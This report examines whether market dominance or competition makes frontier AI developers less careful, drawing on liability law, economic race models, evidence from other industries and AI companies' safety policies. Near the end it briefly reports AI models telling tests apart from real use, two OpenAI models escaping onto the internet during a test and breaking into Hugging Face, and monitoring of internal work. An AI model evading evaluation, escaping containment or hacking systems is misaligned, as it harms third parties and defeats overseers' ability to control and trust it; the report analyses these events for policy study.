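Spence's argument only weakly supports the claim that dominance is dangerous. It compares a monopolist with an ideal rather than with three or four competing developers, who would also pay most attention to customers who might leave. It also covers only the safety that customers value. That leaves out most of the harm a catastrophe does to strangers, for which the law matters more than the market.

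### How much of the harm a large firm pays for

A company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose two developers each have a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and the law makes them liable for all of it. One owns $2 billion and the other $500 billion. The small developer would pay $20 million on average and the large one $500 million. Halving the risk is therefore worth up to $10 million to the small developer and up to $250 million to the large one.

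A dominant firm also imposes less of the hazard externality on other developers, because if an accident turns people against AI, most of the lost profits are its own.

A firm's size helps less with the largest catastrophes, because the damage could exceed the firm's value. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in mid-2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, but an engineered pandemic could cost several times that.

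Size also gives a firm more reason to be careful only if the law makes it pay for the harm it causes. Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, describes a bill, SB 3444, that OpenAI supported and Anthropic opposed. It would free frontier developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for causing more than $1 billion of property damage, if they published their safety plans and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published its plans and was merely negligent might then owe damages for an accident that seriously injured 90 people but nothing for one that seriously injured 100. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the state of mind of whoever caused the harm.

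The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or more than $100 million of computing, according to its text from the Illinois General Assembly. Its protection would therefore go to the companies best able to pay damages. The bill has not passed, and the state senate sent it back to its Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. Anthropic backed a different bill, which would require incident reports and make developers liable for some harms to children. Two leading developers took opposite sides, so being large does not by itself make a company seek immunity.

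### Expecting a rescue

Liability also has less effect on a company that expects the government to pay. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of an accident that would cost it $100 billion, and can halve that chance by spending $2 billion. The spending is worthwhile because it saves the developer $2.5 billion on average. If the developer expects taxpayers to cover half the bill, the average saving falls to $1.25 billion, and it has no financial reason to spend the $2 billion.

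OpenAI's executives discussed government support several times in late 2025. In October, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether the government would eventually insure AI companies as it insures nuclear plants. Altman said he expected the government to become the insurer of last resort because AI would be so important to the economy, but he did not want it to write the insurance policies.

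On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal event that she wanted a government "backstop" or "guarantee" for the company's infrastructure loans, according to ITPro's *‘Governments should not pick winners or losers’*. She soon withdrew the remark. The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025).

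OpenAI had nevertheless asked for help in writing, in a letter of October 27. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited it in her own letter to the White House (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) and read its request for loan guarantees and grants as covering commercial data centers. The passage The Decoder quotes is less specific and asks for support to expand "industrial base capacity and resilience". Warren suspected OpenAI of entangling itself with the government and the economy until the government would have to step in. In *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, Albergotti (2025) responded to such worries by arguing that no technology firm is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley.

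The ties have grown closer since then. By June 2026, OpenAI and the Trump administration were negotiating over a government stake in the company. The Decoder warns that owning shares would give the government its own reason to rescue the company with public money. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse such rescues.

A government guarantee on data-center loans makes borrowing cheaper, so it would mainly help a company build faster. It doesn't compensate the victims of an accident. It would make the company less careful only if the government also rescued the company after a disaster. Even then, shareholders and managers would have good reasons to avoid a disaster if the rescue wiped out the shareholders and replaced the managers. The events of 2025 are evidence that OpenAI wanted public money to share its financial risks, but not that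 it took more safety risks as a result.

### Spending a lead on safety

The best argument for dominance is that it gives the leading developer time to be careful. A developer six months ahead can test its model for four months and still release first, which a developer only a week ahead cannot do. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader uses its lead this way when everyone's capabilities are public.

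In practice, a leading firm could use the months available for testing to extend its lead instead. The firm also has to know how far ahead it is, which is difficult when rivals keep their best models private. If it believes its six-month lead is only one month, it will rush unnecessarily. And some safety work requires the finished model, so a lead that the firm uses up before the model is finished is of little help.

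Time is most useful when combined with liability. Joshua Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies AI that can help both attackers and defenders. A developer can give defenders access first, so they can prepare before attackers get the model. Gans finds that a longer preparation period calls for liability at least as high as a shorter one would, because strong incentives can then take effect while attackers still lack access. Delay also keeps the model from everyone else who would benefit from it, which can justify a shorter period and only partial liability. A developer with a secure lead can choose how long the period lasts, but if a rival is about to release a similar model to everyone, the period ends with that release.

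### When a monopolist releases too early

A lead makes caution affordable, but the company still has to want it. Choi and colleagues work out when a monopolist's preferred release date is also the best one for society. Their model has two periods. The technology is unsafe with probability λ, and the firm has two options:

- **Release at once.** Everyone then learns whether the technology is safe. If it is not, it causes a catastrophe and the firm withdraws it after the first period.
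- **Test first.** The firm spends the first period testing and releases in the second only if the test finds nothing. The test detects an unsafe technology with probability β and never gives a false alarm.

In each period, a safe technology earns the firm a profit *P* and gives customers a surplus *S*, the amount by which they value it above its price. A catastrophe costs society *D*, and the firm pays *L* of that in liability. If both periods count equally, the firm expects 2(1 − λ)*P* − λ*L* from releasing at once and (1 − λ)*P* − λ(1 − β)*L* from testing first. When testing is reasonably good (β above one half), it therefore releases at once if

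λ < *P*/(*P* + β*L*).

For society, *P* + *S* replaces *P* and *D* replaces *L*. The two thresholds are equal only if

(*D* − *L*)/*L* = *S*/*P*.

In words, the ratio of uncompensated harm to liability has to equal the ratio of consumer surplus to profit.

Suppose the profit is $1 billion, the surplus $3 billion, the damage $40 billion, and the test catches 80% of unsafe technologies. Society gains from an immediate release only if the risk is below 11.1%. The firm's own threshold depends on its liability:

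| Liability | Risk below which the firm releases at once |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| $4 billion | 23.8% |
| $10 billion | 11.1% |
| $40 billion | 3.0% |

If the firm's liability is $10 billion, it pays for a quarter of the harm and receives a quarter of the benefit, so the choice that is best for the firm is also best for society. If its liability is $4 billion, a firm facing a 15% risk skips the testing, although society would be better off if it waited. Full liability makes the firm too cautious, because it would pay for all the harm but receive only a quarter of the benefit. With the immunity that SB 3444 offers, the firm would have no financial reason to test.

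Under the same condition, market power can also make a firm less careful. Suppose the monopolist raises its prices, so that its profit doubles to $2 billion and the surplus falls to $2 billion. Society's threshold is still 11.1%, but with the same $10 billion of liability, the firm's threshold rises to 20%. The firm now gets half the benefit instead of a quarter, so its liability would have to rise to $20 billion to keep it as careful as before.

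The model leaves out the existing business that a real technology giant could lose after a catastrophe. That potential loss would affect the firm's decision in much the same way as extra liability. The model also assumes that withdrawing the technology stops the harm. If nobody can withdraw it, the firm can't use what it learns from an early release to prevent further damage, so the case for releasing early is weaker.

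### Two firms and the advantage of going first

Choi and colleagues add a first-mover advantage to the two-firm case. Firms that enter the market together split it equally. If one releases first and its technology is safe, it keeps more than half of the market when the other enters.

Suppose a safe technology earns a monopolist $6 billion a period, liability is $5 billion, and the first mover keeps 80% of the market. The risk that the technology is unsafe is 60%, set high to make the effects easy to see. Testing is perfect, and the two technologies are so similar that either both are safe or neither is.

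Releasing in the first period loses money on average, since 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.6. A company that owned both technologies would therefore wait for the test. If two separate firms both wait, each expects 0.4 × 3 = $1.2 billion. But a firm that releases alone expects

0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 6 − 0.6 × 5 = $1.32 billion,

and leaves its rival with $0.48 billion. If both release at once, each expects $0.9 billion. Each firm does better by releasing whatever the other does, so they both release and end up with $0.9 billion instead of $1.2 billion. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

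The result depends on how the gain from going first compares with the first-period loss of $0.6 billion. When testing is perfect, the gain is the chance that both technologies are safe, times the extra market share, times the profit. Here it is 0.4 × 0.3 × $6 billion = $0.72 billion. This is more than the loss, so both firms release. If the gain is less than half the loss, both wait. If it is between half the loss and the full loss, each firm releases only if it expects the other to, because two firms that release together share the loss. Choi and colleagues describe this case as a race driven by the fear of missing out.

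Similarity between the technologies increases the gain. A head start is valuable only if the rival later arrives with a safe product. If the technologies are unrelated, the rival's may well fail its test, which leaves the other firm with the whole market even if it waited. If they are similar, a firm with a safe product can expect its rival to have one too. The chance that both are safe is (1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ), where ρ is the correlation between their risks:

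| Correlation | Chance that both are safe | Gain from going first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | $0.29 billion | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 28% | $0.50 billion | Each does what it expects of the other |
| 1 | 40% | $0.72 billion | Both release at once |

Similarity between the technologies matters much less when the risk is low. If each has a 5% risk, the chance that both are safe is 90% when they are unrelated and 95% when they are identical, and the gain from going first rises in the same proportion.

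### When each firm waits for the other

Similar technologies can also cause the opposite problem, because one firm's release shows the other whether its own product is safe. Keep the technologies identical, but suppose that the test catches only 85% of unsafe technologies and that the first mover keeps only 55% of the market. Each firm's expected payoff, in billions of dollars, is now quite different:

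| | Perfect test, first mover keeps 80% | 85% test, first mover keeps 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Both release at once | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| It releases and the other waits | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| It waits and the other releases | 0.48 | 1.08 |
| Both wait | 1.20 | 0.78 |

In the right-hand column, each firm would like the other to release first. Neither does, and together they earn $1.57 billion instead of the $1.80 billion they would earn if at least one released immediately.

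If customers would gain a surplus of $6 billion a period, waiting is better for society when a catastrophe would cost more than about $11 billion. Choi and colleagues show more generally that society is best off if neither firm releases early, provided the two periods count equally and the possible damage is large enough. The race is therefore the more serious failure when the risks are catastrophic.

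Waiting would be safer still if the firms shared their test results. In the model, each firm keeps its results private, so an unsafe technology reaches the market if either test misses it, which happens 28% of the time. A single firm with one test would miss it 15% of the time. Two firms that agreed to stop if either test found a problem would miss it about 2% of the time.

Choi and colleagues also study cases in which the tests and the similarity are both imperfect and liability equals one period's profit. As the risk rises from 50%, the typical failure changes from racing to waiting. Above about 73%, no firm releases early, which also maximizes their joint profit. Greater similarity makes racing more likely when racing is the typical failure, and generally makes waiting more likely when waiting is.

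### When dominance makes a firm less careful

If liability is so low that an early release is profitable on average, a monopolist is careless and releases at once, but two competing firms would do the same, so breaking up the monopolist would not make anyone more careful. If liability is high enough that an early release loses money on average, dominance is safer, because a monopolist with a good test waits, while two firms may race.

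The claim that dominant firms are less careful therefore needs a further condition. It holds if customers can recognize an unsafe product and would leave if they had an alternative, which is plausible for wrong answers and leaked data but much less so for a catastrophe. It also holds if a company's size reduces what it expects to pay for the harm it causes, because it can count on a rescue or obtain immunity that a smaller company could not. Finally, it holds if the company's pricing power raises its profits from an early release while its liability stays the same. Governments can address the last two problems without breaking the company up, by raising its liability and making sure that a rescue does not spare its owners.

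Choi and colleagues recommend setting liability correctly first and then reducing the first-mover advantage, for example by supporting open-weight models as a cheap alternative to the leader's product. Supporting open-weight models could partly defeat the purpose, because if many companies build on the same one, their technologies become more similar, which makes a race more likely. Choi and colleagues' model also leaves out safety spending, since firms in it choose only when to release. It supports the view that a dominant firm may wait longer to release, but not that the firm will use the time to make its system safer.

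## What other industries show about competition and safety

Researchers mostly have to look at industries other than AI to find out how often competition makes companies less careful. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research for the governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, companies in highly competitive markets tend to under-invest in safety when their fixed costs are high, an extra customer costs them little, and their product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The report argues that AI meets these conditions but acknowledges that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market are lacking.

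The cited works are a weak basis for such a general claim. They cover labor standards, pollution standards, digital platforms and the sharing of intellectual property. The one industrial example is that early airlines cut corners on safety because their profits were thin, which is attributed to Rose's *Fear of Flying?* (1991). But Rose found that flying kept getting safer after the United States opened its airlines to price competition in 1978.

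Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that competition can discourage caution, but they no longer cite other industries when discussing market failures. In those industries, competition has made some organizations less careful, but where accidents cost companies money, it has had little effect on safety or may even have improved it.

### Racing to be first

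The clearest evidence that a race lowers quality comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on objective measures, such as how much fine detail the experimental data reveal. They first estimated each protein's potential, meaning the number of citations its structure was likely to attract. They based these estimates on facts known before scientists began work on the structure, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

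They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be the subject of a race. Teams finished work on them more than two months faster, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein tested whether quality falls with a protein's potential because important proteins are harder to work on. They looked at structural genomics groups, which receive federal money to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they have less to gain from being first. If difficulty explained the results, quality would fall just as much with potential in these groups, but it fell less. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment across several fields, randomly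 varying how much competition a scientist believed a project faced. More competition led to faster work and fewer quality checks.

The prize for winning does not have to be large to make competitors rush. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that teams that lose a race are less likely to publish in a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations. That risk is enough to make scientists rush, even though anyone can look up the quality scores of the protein structures they publish.

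Later teams often solve the same protein again, which eventually recovers most of the lost quality. But a repeat experiment costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

### Customers who want less safety

Competition usually gives customers more of what they want, which is a problem when they want less safety. For example, the driver of a polluting car would rather pass an emissions test than pay for repairs, and most of the pollution harms other people.

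In New York State, private stations carry out vehicle emissions tests at a price fixed by the state, so they can compete by being lenient but not by charging less. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations. A failed test made a driver 11% less likely to return the next year, and a lost customer takes away repair work worth far more than the test fee of $11 or $27. Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since the average pass rate was 93%, this means that about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead.

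Two comparisons suggest that competition caused the leniency. Stations that test only their own organization's vehicles did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby, and the effect of competition was larger for cars whose results are easier to manipulate. Government audits did not stop the leniency. In 2010, regulators audited every station at least once, sometimes covertly, but revoked only 66 licenses and suspended 109, together about 1.5% of the stations.

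A new rival can have a much larger effect when it ends a monopoly. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where the government decides how many firms inspect vehicles in each local market and what they charge. Using more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles, they compared results for the same vehicles and firms before and after a competitor entered. Entry raised the pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points for the whole inspection, and by about 5 points for the emissions test alone. Because 90% of vehicles had already been passing the emissions test, that 5-point rise halved the number rejected. Air pollution rose by about 20%. Firms became more lenient at least six months before the rival opened, which suggests that they wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time customers had a choice.

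The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where many stations already had several rivals. Once most firms are lenient, one more lenient firm makes little difference. Barahona and colleagues recommend having companies compete for a contract to be the only firm in each market. They estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be under that arrangement.

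The Chilean inspections also covered brakes and other safety equipment, but the extra leniency had no detectable effect on road accidents. A small effect would be hard to detect because accidents have many causes. Barahona and colleagues also suggest that drivers who learn of a fault repair it later or drive more carefully, even if the car passes. Their own safety gives drivers a reason to fix their brakes that they don't have to fix their exhaust.

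Similar results come from other businesses in which the customer benefits from a false report. Bennett and colleagues cite a study that found credit ratings became more generous after a third rating agency entered the market. The rated companies paid for their own ratings. Carmakers have cheated on emissions tests, most famously Volkswagen, which installed devices that could detect a test and change how the car behaved. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that found more cheating where competition was fiercer, as measured by each carmaker's market share and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose.

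### Accidents that cost the company money

Competition can encourage safety when a safety problem stops a company from earning. From the late 1990s, US utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power producers. The utilities had charged regulated prices, but the buyers sold electricity in competitive markets, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the reactors that utilities kept. Safety improved after the sales, and the sold reactors generated more electricity.

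In a summary of this research, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman explains that managers in a competitive electricity market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents. A reactor sells no electricity while it is shut down, so at a price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $960,000 of revenue for each idle day. Maintenance that prevents shutdowns can therefore pay for itself.

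In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) dispute the size of the improvement. They studied unplanned emergency shutdowns, a primary measure of reactor safety, and corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods. The effect became much smaller, and was not statistically significant in data from before 2008 or when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in *Comment* (2019). Lei and Tsai's results weaken the case that the sales made reactors safer, but do not show that the sales made them more dangerous.

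Emergency shutdowns are far more common than meltdowns, and they interrupt electricity sales. An owner could therefore become very good at preventing shutdowns and still spend too little on preventing a rare disaster whose cost it would not fully bear. The plant sales changed how owners earned money more than how many rivals they had, so they are only indirect evidence about market concentration.

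Price competition did not visibly harm airline safety either. Rose cites a study that found the risk of dying on a US domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Flying was already getting safer before airlines could set their own fares, so the fall alone doesn't show that competition was harmless, but Rose found no significant departure from the earlier trend in accidents. If airlines had cut maintenance spending, equipment failures should have caused a growing share of accidents. Instead, accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71%, more than the 54% fall in accidents overall.

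Lower fares also drew travelers out of cars, which are more dangerous than planes. Rose thinks a published estimate of this shift is implausibly large, but even a shift one-fifth that size would save more than 300 lives a year. Fewer US airline passengers than that died in each of the ten years before Rose wrote.

Airlines could compete on price without sacrificing much safety partly because others were monitoring them. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose points out that passengers, employees and insurers have strong reasons to monitor an airline and penalize it for neglecting safety. The government also deregulated only the business side of the industry, and the Federal Aviation Administration continued to regulate safety.

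### Low profits and new companies

Less profitable airlines had more accidents. Rose studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that when an airline's operating margin was 5 percentage points higher (for example, 10% of revenue instead of 5%), it had about 5% fewer accidents and over 15% fewer fatal accidents the following year. The link was strongest for the small and mid-size airlines in this group and may not exist for the largest. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, that the public may know more about their safety, and that regulators may watch them more closely.

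These results support the claim that competition harms safety, but only if competition lowers profits, and Rose says they are not an argument for or against deregulation. They also suggest that a dominant company's profits could help pay for safety. But a dominant company may expect the government to rescue it, and the *International AI Safety Report* says the evidence is mixed on whether government protection makes companies take more risks.

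Safety may not rise or fall steadily as a company's finances improve. BYU reports that Madsen studied 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. The danger is therefore greatest when a company is close to its target, perhaps because a small saving on safety can then be enough to reach it. Madsen does not think managers do this consciously.

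New companies may be riskier than established ones. Rose cites figures for 19 jet airlines that started after deregulation. Their passengers faced a fatality risk of 1 in 870,000 flights, about 14 times the risk on established airlines. But only three of the 19 had a fatal accident, and each had just one, so chance could account for much of the difference. The evidence from New York is stronger because it covers about 2,000 new testing stations. Bennett and colleagues found that these were more likely than established stations to respond to competition by being lenient, and they note that newcomers have few customers and poor odds of survival.

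AI startups may face similar pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that their owners and managers probably worry about survival as well as market dominance, despite the companies' high valuations.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies isolates the three conditions in the *International AI Safety Report*, so they cannot confirm its general claim. They are more useful for comparing the incentives in each industry with those in AI:

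| | Do customers reward safety? | Who sets prices? | Do regulators inspect? | Does being first pay? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein research | Scores are public, but credit favors speed | No prices | No | Yes | Lower quality |
| Vehicle inspection | No, they want to pass | Government | Yes | Little | More leniency |
| Nuclear power | Not directly, but shutdowns lose sales | Market | Yes | No | No clear harm |
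| Airlines | Partly | Airlines | Yes | Little | No clear harm |
| Frontier AI | For everyday failures more than catastrophes | Developers | Only in part | Yes | Few direct studies |

Like the biologists Hill and Stein studied, frontier AI developers gain from finishing first, which is the similarity that matters most for a race. The most valuable projects in the study were also the most rushed, which is worrying if the most valuable AI capabilities are also the most dangerous. A catastrophe caused by rushed AI development could not be corrected by repeating the work, as a hasty biology experiment can.

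Some users prefer an AI model that refuses fewer requests, but a dangerous answer may hurt someone else, as a lenient vehicle inspection can. The outside evaluators who test AI models could also become more lenient if developers choose them, pay them and can replace them. Even a strict evaluator may miss dangerous behavior, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. An AI model can acquire this ability without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to build it into their cars deliberately.

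Competition among companies that build products on an AI model can raise their safety spending, even beyond what would maximize the industry's profit. But in the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, the company that supplies the underlying AI may still spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of its safety work.

The reassuring results for airlines and reactors come from industries where safety problems are frequent and visible. Airlines in Rose's data averaged about 1.35 accidents a year each, most of them not fatal. If such an airline doubled its risk, it could expect 13 or 14 accidents in five years instead of about seven, and regulators, insurers and passengers could notice. If an AI developer doubled its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, its chance of getting through five years without one would fall only from 95% to 90%,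 so its record would probably look just as good.

Airlines also report hazardous events that end without serious harm. In the early 1980s, there were about 29 of these for every accident, which gave regulators many more warnings to learn from. Bengio and colleagues write that a lack of incident reporting in AI makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work.

Companies in older industries also have to pay for more of the harm they cause. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. According to *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), the most plausible reason is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of failures. Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can do the same for AI. Harm can be hard to trace to a particular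 design choice, and several parties share responsibility, including the model's developer, the company that built the application and the user.

Insurance could fill part of this gap. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that if governments required frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, insurers would probably raise the minimum level of precaution, because they do not have to choose between safety research and faster progress. Only a few insurers might offer such policies, which the paper counts as an advantage. The Chilean inspections support that view, since developers with few options could not easily shop around for a lenient insurer. But insurers of AI catastrophes would have to set premiums using tests and expert judgment, without the decades of accident records that airline insurers can use.

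## How AI companies and experimental subjects behave under competitive pressure

Few researchers have directly studied how competition affects safety at AI companies, but the companies themselves provide evidence. Several state in their safety policies that they may relax a safeguard if a rival operates without it. Their employees have publicly described the competitive pressure, and in 2026 two of the leading developers held back despite it.

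### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, a voluntary policy that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company promises once a model has them. A company might promise stricter controls, for example, on any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. By October 2025, 13 organizations had published a framework. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of them measured a model's risk partly against other developers' models:

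| Company | Version | How other developers' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024, replaced in February 2026 | It might lower safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with weaker security are about as capable |
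| Meta | February 2025 | It counts a model as critical only if the harm would not happen without that model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to existing research and tools, which may include other models |

OpenAI's clause is the most explicit of those still in force. If a rival acts this way, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit that it was adjusting its safeguards, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

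The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards to nearly the same level. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still meet the condition. The main protection is therefore the requirement that overall risk must not rise much.

The reasoning behind such clauses is that a terrorist whom one model refuses can use the other. Williams and colleagues find this intuitively reasonable, but note that it holds only if the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both together. The argument is weaker still for accidents. A chatbot that gives harmful medical advice to a certain fraction of its users harms additional people, whatever a rival's chatbot does. The company also has to judge its rival's safeguards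 from outside, although some are secret and it may struggle to measure even its own.

Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose every company ignores any increase in total risk of 5% or less, measured against the current level. After ten increases of 5%, the risk is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times what it was at the start, although nobody approved a 63% increase. Williams and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a faster version, in which one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly do the same to avoid a disadvantage.

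Under Meta's definition, if two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would count as critical, even though the danger is real. Removing one model wouldn't prevent the attack, because the attacker could use the other.

These clauses are good evidence of what companies want to be free to do but weaker evidence of what they have done, because Williams and colleagues record no case of a company using one. The clauses spread quickly. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with the government. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, and within six months the five other companies had published their own provisions. In September 2025, Google DeepMind deleted a line saying that its adoption of the safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it kept the narrower provision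 on security.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's old policy required it to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded its safety controls, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The company removed that requirement in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

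Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic wrote in July that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

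The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, every developer be able to make a strong case that even the most powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. Anthropic promises to pursue ambitious security research projects, but does not guarantee that its own models will have that level of protection.

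The policy change was smaller in practice than it sounds. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. The company also promised to raise its safeguards to match a competitor's if those are more effective and it can adopt them at a similar cost.

Anthropic's argument holds only if the company that pauses is more careful than the companies that overtake it, and any developer can believe that about itself. In Gan's model, where all developers are equally careful, if one of three developers slowed down, it would still achieve about a quarter of what a common rule would.

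However, the policy lost its firm limit. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that Anthropic was giving up hard commitments and would rely on arguments it found reasonable. He agreed with another commentator that the company had "stopped pretending to have red lines". He still appreciated its honesty, because he thought it better to break the commitments openly now than silently later.

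Anthropic weakened its promise to stop training and named competition as a reason, the clearest documented case of a developer doing this with a safety promise. Competition may not have been the only reason. The promise also threatened Anthropic's revenue, and the company blamed weak regulation as well as "heightened competition".

### Testimony from inside the companies

In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement signed by 1,171 of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They described each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately developing capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep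 up. As Shivam points out in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, they did not ask for a pause.

The signatories are well placed to know how much competitive pressure AI companies face, and some of them decide how fast their companies move. Their position also gives them a motive to believe that no company can slow down alone, since that belief excuses their own companies for continuing. They had other concerns besides competition. The statement appeared days after OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked another company, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

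Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September and left the industry. He accused both companies of focusing more on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed how much was at stake, whereas Anthropic understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first" because it believed nobody else would act responsibly (Outlook Business, *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*).

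If Coxon is right about Anthropic, concern about safety can make a race worse. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams with high enmity towards their rivals take more risks. A company can have high enmity just because it is convinced that its rivals are reckless, even if it isn't greedy.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He still works there and had nothing obvious to gain from saying this, so his statement deserves more weight than a departing employee's complaint. However, he was agreeing more about the danger than about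 the effects of competition.

### Restraint without an agreement

Companies have also limited the release of their models when no rival had promised to do the same. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its new model Mythos too dangerous for general sale and gave it only to selected organizations, to help them secure the internet. It later offered the public a restricted version, Fable 5, according to Journal du Net's *IA : plus de 1 100 salariés d'Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta et Google* (2026). The US government then forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 temporarily, but the company had restricted Mythos voluntarily.

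Limiting who can buy a model reduces the developer's revenue but doesn't necessarily slow the race, because the developer can still use the model for its own research. OpenAI went further and slowed training. In July, during a test, two of its models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or reach the internet, and checked each project before allowing it to resume. On August 7, it decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework.

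OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also required automated monitoring of far more of its internal work, and estimated that this used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. This is an unusually precise measure of the trade-off between speed and safety, and OpenAI accepted the extra computing without waiting for others to do the same.

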